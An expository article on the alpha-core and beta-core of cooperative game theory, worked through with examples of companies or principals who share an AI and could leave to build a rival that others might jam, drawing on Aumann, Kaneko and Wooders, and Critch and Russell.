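# Alpha and beta cores: what a group can secure by leaving a shared AI

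## What a group can secure by leaving

The alpha-core and the beta-core are two definitions of a stable agreement from cooperative game theory, the mathematical study of what people, companies or states can gain by acting together. Both count an agreement as stable when no group among its members could do better by leaving. How well a group does after leaving usually depends on how everyone else responds, and the two definitions treat that response differently. *Von Neumann-Morgenstern solutions to cooperative games without side payments* (Aumann and Peleg, 1960) laid the groundwork for both.

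Suppose three companies share an AI and are its principals, the parties whose interests it should serve. The AI earns $12 million a year, and each company takes $4 million. Companies 1 and 2 are thinking of leaving to build their own AI, which would run in one of two data centres, north or south. It would earn $10 million a year, $2 million more than the pair gets now. But company 3 can jam one of the data centres, and a jammed AI earns nothing. Should companies 1 and 2 leave?

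Companies 1 and 2 would gain by leaving the shared AI if company 3 did nothing, but not if company 3 found out where their new AI runs and jammed that data centre. Jamming is a form of interference, which here means any action by one side that lowers what the other side gets from its own AI. To judge whether the equal split is stable, we have to estimate what companies 1 and 2 could count on getting if they left, and that estimate depends on what we assume company 3 would do.

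### From actions to coalitions

A strategic game consists of a list of players, the actions open to each, and the payoff to each from every combination of actions. The three companies form such a game if each has five possible actions: stay with the shared AI, build north, build south, jam north, or jam south. The game is then a table of 125 combinations, each with one payoff per company. We assume that the shared AI runs only while all three companies stay, and that a rival AI needs two builders in the same place.

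A coalition is any group of players, from a single player to the grand coalition of all players. The outsiders are the players not in the coalition under discussion. A coalitional game leaves out the actions and specifies only which payoffs each coalition can secure, for example that companies 1 and 2 can secure 5 between them.

Some situations come in coalitional form from the start. *Games in Coalitional Form* (Kalai 2007) describes three towns, E, W and S, that need water purification plants. Alone they would pay 20, 30 and 50 million dollars. A plant for E and W costs 40, one for E and S costs 60, one for W and S costs 80, and a single plant for all three also costs 80. The towns should build the single plant, but they have to decide who pays what. Suppose S bargains hard, and E pays 18, W pays 27 and S pays 35. Every town pays less than it would alone. But E and W together pay 45, so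 they could both pay less by leaving and building their own plant for 40.

In that case E and W block the agreement. A coalition blocks an agreement if it can secure strictly more for every member. The core is the set of agreements that no coalition blocks. A bill of 15, 25 and 40 belongs to the core of the water game, since no town or pair of towns could build for less than it pays. Francis Edgeworth proposed the idea in 1881, before game theory existed, and Donald Gillies put it into game-theoretic terms in 1959 (Serrano 2007, *Cooperative Games*).

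The water game is easy because a plant for E and W costs 40 whatever S does. With the three companies, what a group gets by leaving depends on what the others do. Their coalitional game therefore has to be derived from the strategic game, and this can be done in more than one way.

### One number for each coalition

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave the first method in their *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). They imagined each coalition S in a two-sided contest with everyone else. The coalition tries to make its members' total payoff as large as possible, and the outsiders, acting as one, try to make it as small as possible. Kaneko and Wooders, in *Utility Theories in Cooperative Games*, write the result as

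v(S) = max over c, min over d, of the sum of Fᵢ(c, d) for all i in S.

Here c is the coalition's joint strategy, d is the outsiders' joint strategy, and Fᵢ(c, d) is the expected payoff to player i. The formula ignores the outsiders' own losses, so v({1, 2}) stays the same even if Company 3 loses money by jamming.

Both sides may randomise, which removes the advantage of moving second. Without randomising, if companies 1 and 2 commit to north first, company 3 jams north and they get 0. If company 3 has to commit first, they go to the other centre and get 10. If the pair instead tosses a coin to choose a centre, they escape half the time whichever one company 3 jams, so they can expect 5. If company 3 tosses a coin, the pair can expect no more than 5, whatever they do. Von Neumann's minimax theorem gives the general result that, in a finite two-sided contest over a single number with randomising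 allowed, the most one side can guarantee equals the least to which the other side can hold it.

So v({1, 2}) = 5, and the pair would not gain by leaving the equal split, which gives them 8. Any two of the three companies can likewise secure 5, and one company alone can secure nothing. The core is therefore every division of the 12 that gives each pair at least 5, which means that no company gets more than 7.

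The result of that calculation depends almost entirely on how the third company is assumed to respond. If a breakaway pair could count on the full 10, each pair would need at least 10, so no company could have more than 2. No division of 12 would then satisfy everybody, and the core would be empty. If a breakaway pair had to count on 0, every division would be stable, including one that gives company 3 all 12.

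### When payoff cannot change hands

A single number can describe what a coalition can secure only if its members can split that total as they like. This assumption, called transferable utility, means that members can shift payoff among themselves one for one. If companies 1 and 2 can pay each other, they could split a total of 5 into 5 and 0, 1 and 4, or any other amounts that add up to 5.

Kaneko and Wooders separate two conditions inside this assumption. First, the rules must permit side payments, which are transfers of money on top of the game's own payoffs. Second, each player's utility must have the form u(x) + m, where x is the outcome and m is the money gained or lost, so that an extra dollar is worth the same to a player whatever the outcome and however rich the player already is. If strategies involve chance, players must also be risk-neutral about money. The second condition is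 reasonable when the transfers are small compared with the players' incomes. It looks much less reasonable when the sums are large, or when something like military security is at stake, for which no payment may be enough.

Under non-transferable utility, members cannot transfer payoff to one another, so a coalition's power is a set of payoff lists, each with one number per member. Suppose the rival AI's earnings are split equally between companies 1 and 2, which cannot pay each other. They can secure (2.5, 2.5) and any list with smaller entries, but not (5, 0), even though its total is also 5.

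Allowing side payments can drastically change which agreements are stable. In an example from Kaneko and Wooders, three voters choose between x and y by majority. Voters 1 and 2 each get 10 from x and nothing from y. Voter 3 gets 15 from y and nothing from x. Without side payments x wins, and the outcome (10, 10, 0) is stable, because voter 3 has nothing to offer either of the others. With side payments, voter 3 can offer voter 1 a payment of 11 to vote for y. Voter 1 gains 1 and voter 3 keeps 4, so the agreement on x is no longer stable. No other agreement is stable either, because voters 1 and 2 can secure 20 between them, each of the other pairs can secure 15, and no division of the 20 available to all three gives every pair as much as it can secure. Three principals who choose by majority which of two objectives their AI has to follow would be in the same position.

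Without side payments, the theory can no longer use a single number for what a group can secure. Kalai credits von Neumann and Morgenstern with the model for transferable utility, John Nash with the two-person case, and Aumann and Peleg with the general case. In *The Core of a Cooperative Game Without Side Payments* (1961), Aumann set out the general theory at length and stressed how much of the old structure survives. In the old theory, the number v(S) defined a set of payoff lists, those whose total is no more than v(S). Without side payments, the set may have a more complicated shape that no single number can describe, so Aumann lets v(S) be the set itself.

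Aumann requires these sets to be closed and convex. If a coalition can secure a list, it must also be able to secure any list with smaller entries. If two coalitions with no members in common can each secure something when they act apart, they must be able to secure both things when they act together. The definition of blocking is almost the same as before, with S blocking an agreement if v(S) contains a list that is strictly better for every member of S. Aumann also proves that, for finite games, the core is the same whether one considers every feasible agreement, only those that give each player at least what he could guarantee alone, only those that no other agreement improves for everybody, or only those that meet both conditions.

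### Alpha and beta

A coalition can "secure" a list in two senses, depending on who moves first. The coalition could fix its strategy first and let the outsiders respond, or the outsiders could fix theirs first and let the coalition respond. Under the old definition, both orders gave the same total, by the minimax theorem. With lists, the two orders need not agree, so each gives a separate definition.

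Let x be a list with one number xᵢ for each member i of S. As before, c is a joint strategy of the coalition and d is a joint strategy of the outsiders.

- S is **alpha-effective** for x if there is a c such that, for every d, Fᵢ(c, d) ≥ xᵢ for all i in S.
- S is **beta-effective** for x if, for every d, there is a c such that Fᵢ(c, d) ≥ xᵢ for all i in S.

The two lines differ only in the order of "there is" and "for every". Under alpha, "there is" comes first, so the coalition has one joint strategy that gives its members at least x whatever the outsiders do. This guarantee holds even if the coalition announces the strategy in advance. Under beta, "for every" comes first, so whatever the outsiders choose, the coalition has a reply that gives its members at least x, but the reply may differ with each choice. Aumann describes alpha as what the coalition can assure itself, and beta as what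 the outsiders cannot effectively prevent.

The joint strategies in both lines are what Aumann calls correlated strategies, which assign a probability to each combination of the members' actions. This lets the members all act on one shared random draw. If companies 1 and 2 both follow one coin toss, they always build in the same place and can expect 5 against any jamming. If each tosses a separate coin, they end up in different places half the time, with no AI, and can guarantee only 2.5 between them. The outsiders may correlate among themselves in the same way, but the two sides' draws are independent. Under beta, the coalition replies to the outsiders' probabilities without seeing the result of their draw, so a breakaway pair that knows company 3 jams by coin toss still expects 5, not 10.

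The minimax theorem makes the two definitions agree for a total but not for a list, because randomising protects outsiders less reliably against a list. When only a total counts, outsiders who must commit first can protect themselves by randomising, as company 3 does with its coin. When each member has to reach a figure of his own, randomising can work against them. Suppose one action of theirs would push member 1 below his figure and another would push member 2 below hers. If the outsiders mix the two, both members may still have enough on average. If they move second, they can see which member the coalition's strategy leaves exposed and choose the action that hurts that member. Moving second can therefore help the outsiders, and alpha lets them do so.

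The two definitions can give different results only if the members' payoffs can vary separately. In the jamming game, companies 1 and 2 always succeed or fail together, so the pair can secure the same lists of payoffs under either definition. The definitions always agree in a two-player game, because the grand coalition has no outsiders and a player alone has only one payoff to protect, so the minimax theorem applies directly. Aumann uses a small matrix to show that three players are enough for the definitions to differ.

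Alpha-effectiveness always implies beta-effectiveness. If a coalition S is alpha-effective for x, it has a strategy c that gives its members at least x against every strategy d the outsiders could choose. Beta-effectiveness for x requires S to have a reply to each d that gives its members at least x, and c is such a reply to every d.

The beta-core therefore lies inside the alpha-core. Suppose a coalition blocks an agreement in the alpha sense. Then it is alpha-effective for a list that is strictly better for all its members. By the argument just given, it is also beta-effective for that list, so it blocks the agreement in the beta sense too. The beta-core thus excludes every agreement that the alpha-core excludes, and perhaps others. Coalitions have more power under the beta definition, and the more a coalition could get by leaving, the fewer agreements can keep it from leaving.

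The reliance on replies also makes beta harder to handle mathematically. Aumann wants two separate coalitions, S and T, to be able to secure together whatever each could secure apart. Under alpha this is immediate, because each coalition can play a strategy that guarantees its outcome whatever the others do. Under beta, S has a good reply to T's strategy and T has a good reply to S's, but it isn't obvious that there is a pair of strategies in which each is a good reply to the other. Aumann needs a fixed-point theorem to show that there is. He grants that alpha looks more straightforward but suspects that beta may turn out to be more significant, for reasons related to repeated games.

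### One AI with several principals

Most work on shared AI has not addressed what a group can secure by leaving. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) model a single AI that acts for two or more principals (individuals, companies or states). Before the AI exists, the principals agree on its policy, a rule that gives the probabilities of its next action based on everything it has observed and done so far. Critch and Russell look for a Pareto-optimal policy, meaning that no other policy is better for one principal without being worse for another.

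If the principals hold the same beliefs, a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi shows that the AI should maximise a weighted sum of their utilities, with fixed weights. Critch and Russell prove that this fails when beliefs differ. The AI must then calculate each principal's expected utility using that principal's own beliefs, and adjust each principal's weight over time in proportion to how well their beliefs predicted what the AI has observed.

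In their example, a robot divides a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Alice is 90% sure the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer the second policy, which amounts to a bet on the colour, and no fixed weights can produce it.

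In terms of the coalitional game, Critch and Russell describe exactly what the grand coalition can secure. Pareto-optimality means that the grand coalition cannot block the policy, but a smaller group or a single principal may still be able to. For example, a robot that always gives Alice the whole cake is Pareto-optimal, since any change would leave her with less, but Bob would leave that agreement if he had any other way of getting cake. To rule out such a policy, one has to know what Bob could secure alone and, with three or more principals, what each smaller group could secure.

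Even the policy that both of them like can later give one of them a reason to leave. Suppose either could leave at any time and get half a cake elsewhere, worth 20. Before the robot sees the cake, both expect 27 from staying, so both stay. If the cake then turns out to be red, Bob is due nothing and would gain 20 by leaving. Critch and Russell expect such contracts to help negotiations, provided that the principals remain willing to honour them once the bets are settled. They list as future work the case in which principals keep some active control over the system after its creation, and note that real principals usually continue to exist in the same environment as their agents. A principal who can withdraw money or data, or build or jam a rival system, has that kind of control.

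The omission matters because Critch's main motive for the paper was to avert an arms race between nations that cannot agree on a policy for a jointly owned AI and so build separate ones, each with less time to make its own system safe. Whether joint ownership holds depends on what a nation would have if it left. With two nations this is fairly simple to work out, because each can only leave alone, and alpha and beta give the same value for a single player. With three, a pair can leave together, and what the pair can secure may depend on whether it has to settle its plans before or after it knows what the third nation will do.

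## Aumann's example, where the two notions differ

Aumann's example uses four pairs of payoffs to show that alpha-effectiveness and beta-effectiveness differ. Players 1 and 2 together choose a row, and player 3 chooses a column. Each cell lists player 1's payoff, then player 2's. Aumann leaves out player 3's payoffs because they don't affect what the pair can secure.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
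| **Row 1** | (1, −1) | (0, 0) |
| **Row 2** | (0, 0) | (−1, 1) |

The pair is beta-effective for (0, 0) because, if they know what player 3 will do, they can always reply so that neither member expects a loss. They answer column 1 with row 2, and column 2 with row 1, and both get 0. If player 3 randomises, choosing column 1 with probability t, the pair chooses row 1 with probability 1 − t. The cells (1, −1) and (−1, 1) then come up equally often, so the gains and losses cancel and each member still expects 0.

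Now suppose the pair commits first to playing row 1 with probability q. If player 3 answers with column 2, player 1 expects q − 1, which is a loss unless q = 1. If player 3 answers with column 1, player 2 expects −q, which is a loss unless q = 0. No value of q guarantees both members at least 0, so the pair is not alpha-effective for (0, 0).

### Both sets in full

Adding 1 to every payoff makes it easier to see everything the pair can secure. It removes the negative numbers and moves the target from (0, 0) to (1, 1), but otherwise leaves the game unchanged. The cells in the top row become (2, 0) and (1, 1), and those in the bottom row become (1, 1) and (0, 2).

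Every cell now holds two units of payoff, and the game has a simple reading: the pair hands out one unit, and player 3 hands out the other. Row 1 gives the pair's unit to player 1, and row 2 gives it to player 2. Column 1 gives player 3's unit to player 1, and column 2 gives it to player 2. With probabilities q for row 1 and t for column 1, player 1 expects

q + t,

and player 2 expects

(1 − q) + (1 − t) = 2 − q − t.

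Under alpha, the pair fixes q and player 3 then chooses t. The worst case for player 1 is t = 0, which leaves q. The worst case for player 2 is t = 1, which leaves 1 − q. So the pair can guarantee the list (q, 1 − q), and any list with smaller entries. As q runs from 0 to 1, these lists trace a straight line from (0, 1) to (1, 0). The alpha set therefore consists of all lists (x₁, x₂) with

x₁ ≤ 1, x₂ ≤ 1 and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1.

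The members can count only on the unit they hand out themselves. Either of them might get nothing from player 3.

Under beta, t comes first. By varying q from 0 to 1, the pair can give player 1 anything from t to 1 + t, and player 2 gets the rest of the two units. Against a given t, the pair can therefore reach a list (x₁, x₂) exactly when x₁ ≤ 1 + t, x₂ ≤ 2 − t and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 2. A list belongs to the beta set only if this holds for every t. The limit on x₁ is tightest at t = 0 and the limit on x₂ is tightest at t = 1, which leaves

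x₁ ≤ 1 and x₂ ≤ 1.

The limit on the sum then holds automatically. The best list in this set is (1, 1), and the pair reaches it by setting q = 1 − t. This gives each member the same share of the pair's own unit as the other member gets of player 3's unit.

If we plot player 1's payoff against player 2's and leave out negative payoffs, the alpha set is a triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the beta set is the square that adds the corner (1, 1). An agreement that gave players 1 and 2 a payoff of 0.8 each would lie inside the square but outside the triangle. The pair could block it in the beta sense, since they can secure 1 each, but not in the alpha sense, since no guarantee gives both of them more than 0.8.

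The alpha guarantee is worse than any outcome the pair can actually get. Players 1 and 2 always have two units between them, so if player 1 ends up with only q, player 2 has 2 − q. The guaranteed list (q, 1 − q) combines each member's worst case, and player 3 cannot bring about both at once. It is still the correct guarantee under alpha, because each member wants a figure to rely on before knowing which of them player 3 will favour, and those figures cannot add up to more than 1.

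### Why the pair needs to know

In this game, player 3 cannot reduce the pair's total payoff, because every move that takes payoff from one member gives the same amount to the other. The pair can undo this transfer by making a choice that favors the member who lost, but only if it knows which member player 3 has favored.

*Blackwell Approachability and Low-Regret Learning are Equivalent* (Abernethy, Bartlett and Hazan, 2010) gives an even simpler example of the same difficulty. Two sides each choose a number between 0 and 1, and the first side succeeds only if the numbers match. It can copy the other side's number if it knows it, but otherwise no choice is sure to work. Aumann's pair is in much the same position when it aims at (1, 1), because only q = 1 − t works.

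The pair can guarantee smaller payoffs with only rough knowledge of t. With no information about t, the best equal guarantee is 1/2 each. If the pair learns only whether t is above or below one half, they can set q = 1/4 when it is above and q = 3/4 when it is below. In both cases q + t stays between 3/4 and 5/4, so each member gets at least 3/4. If they learn which quarter of the range t falls in, they can secure 7/8 each. Alpha is the extreme case where the pair knows nothing about the outsiders' strategy, and beta is the opposite extreme, where they know its probabilities exactly.

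The choice between the two definitions therefore depends partly on what each side knows when it acts. Beta suits a pair that can learn how player 3 behaves before choosing its own actions, for instance by watching many earlier rounds of the same game. Alpha suits a pair that must commit once to a plan that player 3 can observe.

The example also depends on player 3 having no single move that is worst for both members. An outsider who could cut the power to everything a coalition builds might have one strategy that leaves every member at least as badly off as any other strategy would, whatever the coalition does. If so, any reply that secures the members a given payoff against that strategy gives them at least as much against all the others, so anything the coalition can secure in the beta sense it can also secure in the alpha sense, even without side payments.

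### When the order of moves makes no difference

The minimax theorem implies that the two definitions agree for a player acting alone, and so in every two-player game, as long as the game is finite and the players can randomise. If either condition fails, the definitions can differ.

*Deriving cooperative games from non-cooperative ones* (Apt, 2010) gives an example in which the two definitions differ when players can't randomise. Two players each choose between two actions. Player 1 gets one point if the choices match, and player 2 gets it if they don't. Whoever moves second can always get the point, so under beta each player alone can secure 1. Since there is only one point, no division of it can satisfy both players. Under alpha, each can secure only 0. If the players can toss coins, both definitions give each of them 1/2, so splitting the point equally satisfies both players.

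The theorem can fail when players have infinitely many actions. For example, if two players each name a whole number and the higher number wins, a player who knows the other's strategy can make his chance of winning as close to certain as he likes, even if the other randomises. A player who has to commit first can guarantee almost nothing, because however he randomises, the other player can name a number high enough to win nearly always.

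The minimax theorem does not do the same for a coalition of two, and a general result by Abernethy and colleagues shows why. Applied to coalitions, the result implies that a coalition is beta-effective for a list x exactly when, for every choice of weights of zero or more on its members' payoffs, it has a strategy that guarantees a weighted total at least as high as that of x.

The proof in one direction uses the minimax theorem again. If the coalition always has a reply that gives every member enough, the same reply gives enough of any weighted total. Because a weighted total is a single number, the theorem implies that the coalition also has a fixed strategy that guarantees it. For the other direction, suppose the outsiders have a strategy to which the coalition has no adequate reply. The lists that the coalition can reach against it form a convex set that doesn't overlap with the lists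 that would be good enough, so a straight line (or a flat surface, if there are more than two members) separates the two. The slope of that line gives weights for which the coalition cannot guarantee the total.

In Aumann's game the target is (1, 1), so with weights w₁ and w₂ the pair has to guarantee w₁ + w₂. If player 1 has the larger weight, the pair chooses row 1 and gives its unit to player 1. The worst player 3 can do is give the other unit to player 2, which makes the total exactly w₁ + w₂. If player 2 has the larger weight, the same argument works with row 2. If the weights are equal, any choice works, because the unweighted total never changes. So the pair can guarantee the required total for any weights, but the row it needs depends on which weight is larger. Beta-effectiveness allows the strategy to depend on the weights, while alpha-effectiveness requires one strategy that works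 for all of them.

With transferable utility, members care only about how much there is to share, so only equal weights matter. One set of weights requires only one strategy, so in finite games the two definitions agree for coalitions of any size. In Aumann's game the total is always 2, and the pair can secure any division of it under either definition. If player 3's unit goes to player 1, player 1 can transfer the agreed amount to player 2.

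The payment has to depend on the outcome, because a fixed sum agreed in advance doesn't help. If player 1 promises player 2 a fixed amount m, player 1 can count on q − m and player 2 on 1 − q + m, which still add up to 1. Members who can pay each other only fixed sums, or who cannot observe each other's gains well enough to settle up afterwards, are therefore no better protected as a pair than members who cannot pay at all. Settling up afterwards has the same effect as knowing player 3's move in advance, since in both cases the pair can correct the imbalance once it knows which member would get less.

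### Straight edges and curved ones

The triangle and the square both have straight edges. Aumann found that in a finite game the alpha set is always a polyhedron, but the beta set may not be. A polyhedron is a region with finitely many flat faces (or straight edges, in two dimensions).

The alpha set has flat faces because a coalition testing a fixed strategy needs to check it only against the outsiders' definite actions. If each member gets enough against every one of those, each also gets enough against any mixture, since the expected payoff from a mixture is an average. A finite game has finitely many such actions, and each gives one linear inequality per member. Finitely many linear inequalities describe a polyhedron, and it remains one when we drop the coalition's own probabilities and keep only the payoffs. This also makes the alpha set comparatively easy to compute, since linear programming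 can test whether a given list of payoffs belongs to it.

For beta, checking only the outsiders' definite actions may not be enough. Each mixture the outsiders could choose leaves the coalition with its own set of reachable lists, and the beta set is the intersection of these sets. There are infinitely many mixtures, and each can exclude slightly different lists. In the original matrix, checking the definite actions is enough, because column 2 sets the limit on x₁, column 1 sets the limit on x₂, and mixtures of the two add no further limits.

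Aumann gets a curved edge by lowering only player 2's payoff in the bottom right cell, from 1 to 0, so that the cell becomes (−1, 0). After adding 1 to every payoff as before, player 1 still expects q + t, but player 2 now expects 1 − qt.

The alpha set stays the same because, with q fixed, player 3 can still reduce player 1's payoff to q by playing column 2, or player 2's to 1 − q by playing column 1.

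For the beta set, fix a target x₁ between 0 and 1 for player 1 and ask how much player 2 can have as well. Against a given t, the pair has to set q to at least x₁ − t. It should go no higher than it must, since a higher q costs player 2 more. If t is below x₁, player 2 is then left with 1 − t(x₁ − t). Player 3 does most damage by making t(x₁ − t) as large as possible, which means choosing t = x₁/2. So the most that player 2 can secure alongside x₁ is

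x₂ = 1 − x₁²/4.

This is part of a parabola, running from (0, 1) to (1, 3/4). The beta set is still larger than the alpha set, but it no longer contains (1, 1).

In the changed game, player 3 can keep the other two players from both getting an expected payoff of 1 by tossing a coin to choose the column, but not by picking either column outright. If player 3 picked a column outright, the pair could respond to column 1 with row 2 and to column 2 with row 1, and both members would get 1. If player 3 tosses a coin, the pair has to choose row 1 at least half the time to give player 1 an expected payoff of 1. Row 1 and column 1 then coincide a quarter of the time, and player 2 gets nothing when they do, which lowers player 2's expected payoff to 3/4. In the original matrix, the same coin toss doesn't help player 3. Row 1 and column 1 coincide just as often, but player 2 makes up the loss when row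 2 and column 2 coincide. Aumann removed this compensating gain in the changed game.

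## Three principals, a rival AI and interference

Aumann's matrix shows what two players can secure together, but it has no agreement for them to leave. This invented example adds one. Three principals share an AI worth 3, and an agreement splits that 3 into nonnegative shares (x₁, x₂, x₃). The shared AI runs only while all three stay. Principals 1 and 2 can leave together and build a rival AI. Any other group that leaves gets 0.

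The rival is worth 2 in total, less than the shared AI, and two choices determine who benefits from it. Principals 1 and 2 choose between design A, which favours principal 1, and design B, which favours principal 2. Principal 3 owns the network that connects them to the rival and can slow either connection. Interference a slows principal 2's connection, which leaves more capacity for principal 1, and interference b does the reverse. Each cell of the table lists principal 1's payoff, then principal 2's. Principal 3 gets 0 in every case.

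| | Interference a | Interference b |
|---|---|---|
| **Design A** | (2, 0) | (1, 1) |
| **Design B** | (1, 1) | (0, 2) |

These are Aumann's payoffs with 1 added to each, so the lists of payoffs the pair can secure again form a triangle under alpha and a square under beta. Both sides may randomise. The three principals can split the shared AI's value however they like, for instance by dividing its running time. The design and the network determine who gets the rival's value, and for now principals 1 and 2 cannot pay each other.

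Only principals 1 and 2, acting together, can block a split. A principal alone, or a pair that includes principal 3, would get 0 by leaving, and no split gives anyone less than 0. All three together cannot improve a split for everybody, because the shares in every split already add up to the full 3. A split is therefore stable unless principals 1 and 2 could both secure more by moving to the rival together.

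We can compare the assumptions by drawing all the possible splits as a triangle with corners (3, 0, 0), (0, 3, 0) and (0, 0, 3). The lines on which some principal gets exactly 1 or exactly 2 divide it into nine small triangles of equal size, so we can find the share of splits that are stable under each assumption by counting small triangles. This share measures how much each assumption rules out, not which split the principals are likely to choose.

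### Alpha, beta and no interference

Under alpha, the pair can guarantee q for principal 1 and 1 − q for principal 2, for any q between 0 and 1. Both do better than in the agreement if q is above x₁ and 1 − q is above x₂, and such a q exists exactly when x₁ + x₂ is below 1. The alpha-core therefore consists of the splits with

x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1.

It leaves out only the small triangle in which principal 3 takes more than 2, so it contains 8/9 of all splits.

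Under beta, the pair can secure 1 for each member, so it blocks any split in which x₁ and x₂ are both below 1. The beta-core consists of the splits with

x₁ ≥ 1 or x₂ ≥ 1 (or both).

This leaves out one more small triangle, next to the corner that alpha excludes, and 7/9 of all splits remain.

The split (0.8, 0.8, 1.4) lies in that extra triangle, so it is stable under alpha but not under beta.

Principal 3 can keep at most 2 under either definition, but the definitions differ in how the remaining 1 can be divided. Under alpha any division is stable, including (0.5, 0.5, 2). Under beta the whole 1 has to go to a single member, as in (1, 0, 2) or (0, 1, 2). With (1, 0, 2), principal 3 can answer a departure with interference b, which holds principal 1 to at most 1, so principal 1 has nothing to gain and principal 2 cannot leave alone. Equal shares for principals 1 and 2 under beta would have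 to be at least 1 each, leaving at most 1 for principal 3, so principal 3 does better by favouring one of them.

This also means that a lottery between two stable agreements may be unstable. If the three principals toss a coin between (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 2), principals 1 and 2 each expect 0.5. Before the toss, both would rather leave for the rival, which can give them 1 each. This problem does not arise under alpha in this game, because the average of two splits with x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1 also satisfies x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1.

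Now suppose that principal 3 has no influence over the rival, and that the pair controls the network as well as the design. It can then divide the 2 in any way between (2, 0) and (0, 2). It blocks every split that gives its members less than 2 between them, so the core consists of the splits with

x₁ + x₂ ≥ 2.

Principal 3 can keep no more than 1. The pair blocks four of the nine small triangles, and the core falls to 5/9.

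The split (1.2, 0.5, 1.3) is stable under beta but unstable without interference. Under beta, principal 3 protects it by choosing b. Principal 1 then gets at most 1 from the rival AI, so prefers the 1.2 from the split. Without interference, principals 1 and 2 can build design A and choose a with probability 0.35. Principal 1 then expects 1.35 and principal 2 expects 0.65, so both gain by leaving.

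Moving from the split (0.8, 0.8, 1.4) to (1.2, 0.5, 1.3) transfers 0.3 from principal 2 and 0.1 from principal 3 to principal 1. Under beta, principal 3's small sacrifice makes an unstable agreement stable. Principal 2 is worse off than before and no longer has the partner it would need to leave.

Principal 3 benefits partly from being free to choose between a and b. If the network were permanently set to a, the pair would still have 2 in total, but principal 2 could never get more than 1 of it. The pair would then block any split with x₁ + x₂ below 2 and x₂ below 1. These splits fill three of the nine small triangles, so the core would be 6/9. At the split (1.2, 0.5, 1.3), for example, both members of the pair can do better if principal 3 chooses a, but not if it chooses b.

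### Destroying the rival

Interference a and b only move payoff from one member of the pair to the other. If principal 3 can also cut off the rival, so that both members get 0, the pair can no longer guarantee its members more than 0. Every split is then stable under both alpha and beta, including (0, 0, 3), which gives principal 3 everything.

Even partial damage greatly reduces what the pair can block. Suppose principal 3 can halve whatever each member gets from the rival, and can still choose between a and b. Each payoff the pair can secure is then halved. The region of splits the pair can block becomes half as long and half as wide, so its area falls to a quarter of what it was, which is 1/36 of all splits under alpha and 2/36 under beta.

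What a coalition can secure by leaving depends on which reactions by outsiders are counted. Martins-da-Rocha and Yannelis (2025), in *Non-emptiness of the alpha-core*, discuss games in which each coalition can use only certain joint strategies. An earlier definition held the departing coalition to its feasible strategies but let outsiders react with strategies they could not carry out. Yannelis had objected in 1991 that there is no reason to treat the two sides differently. Martins-da-Rocha and Yannelis propose an intermediate rule and construct an example in which the core gets strictly smaller each time the outsiders lose some freedom to react.

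With three principals, the objection would apply if principal 3 needed the shared AI to attack the rival. The shared AI stops running when the pair leaves, so principal 3 could no longer attack. If principal 3 had no other way to interfere, the core would be 5/9 of all splits instead of the whole triangle.

### Payments between principals 1 and 2

As in Aumann's game, side payments within the pair remove the difference between alpha and beta. They also make interference a and b useless, because the pair's payoffs add up to 2 in every cell of the table and the pair can divide that total as it likes.

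The pair then blocks any split with x₁ + x₂ below 2, and the core is 5/9 under alpha, under beta and without interference. Principals 1 and 2 can block the earlier split (0.8, 0.8, 1.4) by agreeing that whichever earns more from the rival will pay the other principal half the difference. Each then gets 1 in every cell of the table, so they can commit to a design in advance regardless of what principal 3 does with the network.

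Real transfers often cost something. Bludov and Musin (2025), in *On Scarf's Theorem for Generalized Cooperative Games*, give the example of a player who has to pay a bank fee to pass on part of a joint payment, so the total depends on how the two divide it. Even a very large fee would not stop principals 1 and 2 from gaining by leaving the agreement (0.8, 0.8, 1.4). Suppose half of every transfer is lost, and the pair chooses its design by a coin toss. Whatever principal 3 does, half the time both members get 1. The rest of the time one gets 2 and the other gets nothing. The one with 2 can then pay 4/3, of which 2/3 arrives, leaving each with 2/3. On average each gets about 0.83, which is more than 0.8.

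Payments can only redistribute what the rival AI earns, so they cannot make up for interference that lowers the total. Before asking whether a breakaway group can pay its members, one therefore has to ask whether interference would lower the total benefit from the group's AI or change who receives it. Cutting the power lowers the total, while slowing one user's connection might shift the benefit to someone else if they can use the spare capacity.

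### If principal 3 keeps an AI of its own

So far principal 3 has been left with nothing after a split. Suppose instead that it keeps an AI worth 1, whatever the other two do. Principal 3 can then secure 1 by leaving alone, so it blocks any split that gives it less. This adds the condition

x₃ ≥ 1.

No other group gains a new reason to leave. For example, principals 1 and 3 could leave and share principal 3's AI, but it is worth only 1, and principal 3's own share must already be at least that much.

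The splits with x₃ ≥ 1 fill four of the nine small triangles. Under alpha, the pair blocks one of the four, so 3/9 of all splits are stable. Under beta, it blocks two, so 2/9 are stable. Principal 1 gets at least 1 in one of the remaining triangles, and principal 2 does in the other. The two triangles meet only at the equal split (1, 1, 1). Without interference, the pair needs at least 2 and principal 3 needs at least 1, which adds up to exactly 3. The stable splits are then only the line segment from (2, 0, 1) to (0, 2, 1), which has no area.

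| What principal 3 can do to the rival | Stable splits if principal 3 has no AI after a split | Stable splits if it keeps an AI worth 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Destroy it | All | 4/9 |
| Choose a or b, under alpha | 8/9 | 3/9 |
| Choose a or b, under beta | 7/9 | 2/9 |
| Nothing, or choose a or b when the pair can make side payments | 5/9 | A line segment |

Without interference, the core is only a line segment because the shared AI is worth no more than the two AIs that would replace it. Principal 3 therefore gets exactly what it could get alone, and only the division between principals 1 and 2 is still open. Interference leaves more to bargain over. Under alpha, principals 1 and 2 can guarantee themselves only 1 in total and principal 3 can guarantee itself 1, so the remaining 1 of the shared AI's value could go to any of the three.

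If principal 3's own AI were worth 1.5, no split would be stable without interference, since the two sides would need 3.5 in total and the shared AI is worth only 3. Under alpha, some splits would remain stable, such as (0.7, 0.7, 1.6). The prospect of interference would then keep the principals sharing an AI worth less than the two separate AIs. Bludov and Musin note that cooperative game theory usually assumes that the grand coalition does at least as well as the players could by dividing into groups. This case is excluded under that assumption, because the three principals could agree to separate peacefully and collect the 3.5. In practice, a peaceful separation requires each side to trust that the other will leave its AI alone.

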